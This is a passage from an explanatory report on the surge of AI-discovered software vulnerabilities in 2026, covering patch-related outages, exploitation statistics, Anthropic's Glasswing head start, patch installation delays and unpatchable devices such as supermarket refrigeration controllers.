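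Installing patches quickly has its own risks. In mid-November, a failure at Microsoft cut off email and other services for more than a day. A separate fault at the US Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights nationwide for over four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA had problems within days. Senator Mark Warner blamed the rush to fix flaws found by AI, Singh reports in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Anne Neuberger, a former NSA official, suspected the same cause for the NSA's outage.

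The organisations' own explanations support this only in part. WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, without saying what the fix was for, and that JPMorgan blamed a software bug. The clearest official link comes from the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, who told Fox News that some systems had failed to restart after urgent patching of the PHP programming language and that this had happened at the NSA, according to HeadTopics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*. The NSA itself spoke of routine maintenance.

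Even one such outage gives other organisations a reason to test patches for longer. Lohn and Jackson already described companies that put off updates for fear of disrupting their work. If more companies do this, the 144-day average will rise when it needs to fall.

### Are attackers using more flaws?

The increases in reports and patches mean more work for defenders, but they don't show that more people are being harmed. The closest available measure of harm is the number of flaws that attackers have used. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a public list of these flaws. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the list in 2026 by 27 November, compared with 224 in 2025. That is a 45% increase, in a year when the number of CVE records more than doubled.

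VulnCheck's wider list grew by 1,363 in 2026, or about 1.4% of the year's CVE records, and the company describes that share as stable. Because the total number of flaws has roughly doubled, the number needing urgent action has also roughly doubled by this measure. By CISA's measure, it has grown by nearly half. FIRST's researchers argued in June that teams patching live systems could expect a steady load because urgent flaws were a steady fraction of the total, but that would be true only if the total were steady too.

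A longer list may partly reflect better detection, just as a longer CVE catalogue partly reflects more searching. CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025* gives a VulnCheck figure of 422 for 2025, but it covers only flaws published that year, so comparing it with the 1,363 would exaggerate the increase. None of the lists records victims or losses, and none includes flaws that attackers still use in secret. Allodi found that a few flaws attract most attacks, so the number of flaws in use could double with little change in harm, or stay level while harm rose sharply.

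So far, attackers are known to have used few of the flaws that Anthropic's models found. VulnCheck traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and found evidence that attackers had used two of the flaws. At the usual rate of 1.4%, they would have used about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in twenty. The low number could also mean that attackers haven't had time, that software makers fixed the flaws before publishing them, or that the flaws are hard to use.

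A case from France shows how soon attacks can begin when no fix is coming. In March, Copeland stopped releasing patches for the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use to run their refrigeration. VulnCheck then published 14 flaws in the device, one of which lets an attacker take full control with a single request and no password. VulnCheck's decoy devices recorded the first attempted attack an hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US National Vulnerability Database.

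French investigators had found that the saboteurs who attacked the refrigeration of about 700 supermarkets broke into controllers from the same product family, among other equipment. France blames a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. VulnCheck's decoys caught opportunists with no connection to that campaign, so publishing the 14 flaws did not cause the sabotage, but it did give other attackers instructions for attacking a device that its owners can't patch.

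### How long the danger might last

Most forecasters expect a dangerous period followed by an advantage for defenders. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic expect powerful models to help defenders more than attackers once the field has settled, but warn that the transition "may be tumultuous regardless". They compare the models with fuzzers, which people also feared would help attackers, but which defenders later adopted on a large scale. The comparison is reasonable but limited, because fuzzing did little against attackers who searched in other ways. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the forecast, since it sells these tools.

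Schneier makes a similar forecast for different reasons in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* He expects more break-ins in the short term, because finding and exploiting a flaw seems easier than finding and fixing it, and because many systems never get patches. In the long run he expects defenders to gain, because AI systems will write safer code and find and fix flaws as a normal part of development.

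Few people give dates for the transition. The writer who guessed that Mythos Preview and earlier tools had found 70–80% of the severe flaws expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult, mainly because users install patches slowly. He expects break-ins by AI agents inside company networks to remain a problem for much longer, because they don't depend on new flaws.

In November, a British newspaper reported a warning from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, that a wave of vulnerabilities was only months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Hendrix and Faler, who list the warning, had not seen Clinton's original post. They also list a more hopeful report from the same month that Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux kernel development, saw signs that the surge in patches caused by AI had peaked. Curl's maintainers were confirming vulnerabilities faster than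 ever that autumn, so a peak in Linux may not mean a peak in other projects.

Lohn and Jackson come closest to predicting a lasting advantage for attackers, because they think creative tools could keep finding flaws for many years. The optimists are right only if the remaining flaws can be exhausted in practice, or if programmers stop adding new ones.

The forecasts conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different software. A browser with a large security team and automatic updates could get through the transition in months. A refrigeration controller whose maker has stopped supporting it will still be vulnerable when the browser is safe, and attackers will have better tools by then. Schneier (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* that defenders have the advantage in new software, but that in old software the advantage depends on whether anyone can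 patch it. He expects attackers to concentrate on software that nobody can patch.

### What a head start buys

Anthropic responded to the danger by giving defenders the model first. *Project Glasswing* (2026), its April announcement of the programme, names eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and promises access to more than 40 others. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. In October it opened its most capable models to security professionals who pass a review, with three levels of access.

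A year's head start cuts the number of flaws that attackers find first by about three quarters, if defenders fix everything they find and users install the fixes at once. In practice, users take time to install them. The table uses Lohn and Jackson's installation curve to show how many machines would have a patch by the day attackers got an equally good tool, if the patch came out on the first day of the head start.

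| Head start | Average installation delay of 144 days | Average delay of 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five weeks | 22% | 70% |
| Six months | 72% | 99.8% |
| One year | 92% | over 99.9% |

If users install patches slowly, more than a quarter of machines are still vulnerable after six months. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a patch exists on the first day. Maintainers had released only 97 patches for Anthropic's reports in the first six weeks. Restricting access to Mythos Preview protects users only from flaws that aren't yet public, because attackers don't need it to read a published patch.

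The real head start was probably short. By 14 May, five weeks after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on general sale, comparable in capability to Mythos, according to Schneier. AISLE had reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. Schneier also suspected that Anthropic restricted the release partly because of cost, since Mythos was expensive to run and the company seemed to lack the computing power for a general release.

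Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit a head start more firmly than rival products do. A company can refuse or monitor dangerous requests to a model on its own machines, but not to one a criminal runs at home. Schneier expects company monitoring to become increasingly irrelevant for that reason. The head start gained by restricting a model therefore depends on how far open models lag behind, which the company can't control.

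Even a short head start has some value, especially for organisations that can fix their own code. Most of Anthropic's partners found hundreds of serious flaws each in the first month. Companies using a related Anthropic product, which ran on a model already on the market, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes this speed mostly to the companies fixing their own software, so they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

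### Fixing flaws before users have them

Searching new code before release avoids the patch lag. If the maker of the booking software had found the guessable number during testing, there would have been no announcement, no patch for an attacker to study, and nothing for three hundred hotels to install. OSS-Fuzz and curl's AI reviewers already work this way. Much of Carlini and colleagues' long-run optimism depends on searching code before release.

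Searching code for flaws before release, like moving to memory-safe languages, slows the arrival of new flaws, but flaws in software already in use still need patches. It also depends on somebody running the search. Help Net Security points out that people now use AI assistants to create throwaway programs, whose flaws never reach a public database. Schneier is less worried about these programs because outsiders usually can't get the code to study it, but he notes that many will stay in use for years.

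### People to write the patches

Volunteers run many of the open-source projects that companies depend on, and their work is now the slowest step in fixing flaws. In April, Anthropic committed $4 million to open-source security organisations, compared with up to $100 million in credits for a bug-finding tool that adds to the volunteers' workload. Paying maintainers would help fix the 4,458 reported flaws that were still unpatched in November.

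Sending maintainers fewer poor reports would also help. Anthropic acknowledged in an October statement that its outside reviewers can't keep up with its models (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026). It therefore increasingly lets maintainers sort the findings themselves, and has sent thousands of unchecked reports to those who asked for everything. This shifts the work of checking reports to maintainers without increasing the overall capacity to do it.

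AI systems can both find flaws and write patches, so Lohn and Jackson's low estimate of automatic patch writing may be out of date for projects with long backlogs. Schneier doubts that AI will fix flaws as easily as it finds them, because a programmer has to understand how a change will affect the rest of the program. In the 1970s, many of the failures IBM's customers had came from earlier repairs. A maintainer still has to check each proposed patch, though this takes less time than writing one.

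### Installing them sooner

The race model gives the strongest case for automatic updates. Cutting the average installation delay from 144 days to 29 protects users more than any improvement in patch writing, and it helps even against attackers who have an exploit on the first day. Anthropic advises software makers to make updates as easy as possible and to press users who keep putting them off. A monthly maintenance schedule alone adds an average delay of 15 days, and an attacker may need only 30 minutes. Anand recommends that administrators install security patches at once instead of waiting for the monthly maintenance day.

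The November failures are the obvious objection to automatic updates, because a faulty update that installs itself everywhere at once can stop more machines than most attackers could. Schneier suggests that AI could test each patch on a copy of an organisation's systems before it reaches the real ones. If this works, it would remove the main reason for delay, but he presents it as a possibility, not as current practice.

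Organisations that can't install every patch can install the most urgent ones first. In June, CISA dropped fixed patching deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers are already using and with machines that anyone can reach over the internet. Attackers use only about 1.4% of flaws, so this saves a lot of work. However, a flaw joins the list of exploited flaws only after somebody has attacked with it, and the supermarkets had less than two hours between publication and the first attempt.

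### Machines that nobody can patch

Extra patching can't shorten the transition for devices whose makers no longer support them. Schneier counts much of the software in cars, security cameras, power grids and chemical plants among the hard cases because it often has no security team and sometimes can't receive updates. He suggests systems that inspect incoming traffic and block attacks before they reach the vulnerable software. These would be less reliable than fixing the software but wouldn't need the maker's help.

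Owners can also make such a device harder to reach. Clubic advises shops with an XWEB EVO never to leave it open to the internet, to put it behind a private network connection, and to plan its replacement. Disconnecting it from the internet takes an afternoon and protects against outside attackers, but not against one who has already broken into the shop's network. Replacing it removes the 14 published flaws and any undiscovered ones, though the new controller will have flaws of its own.
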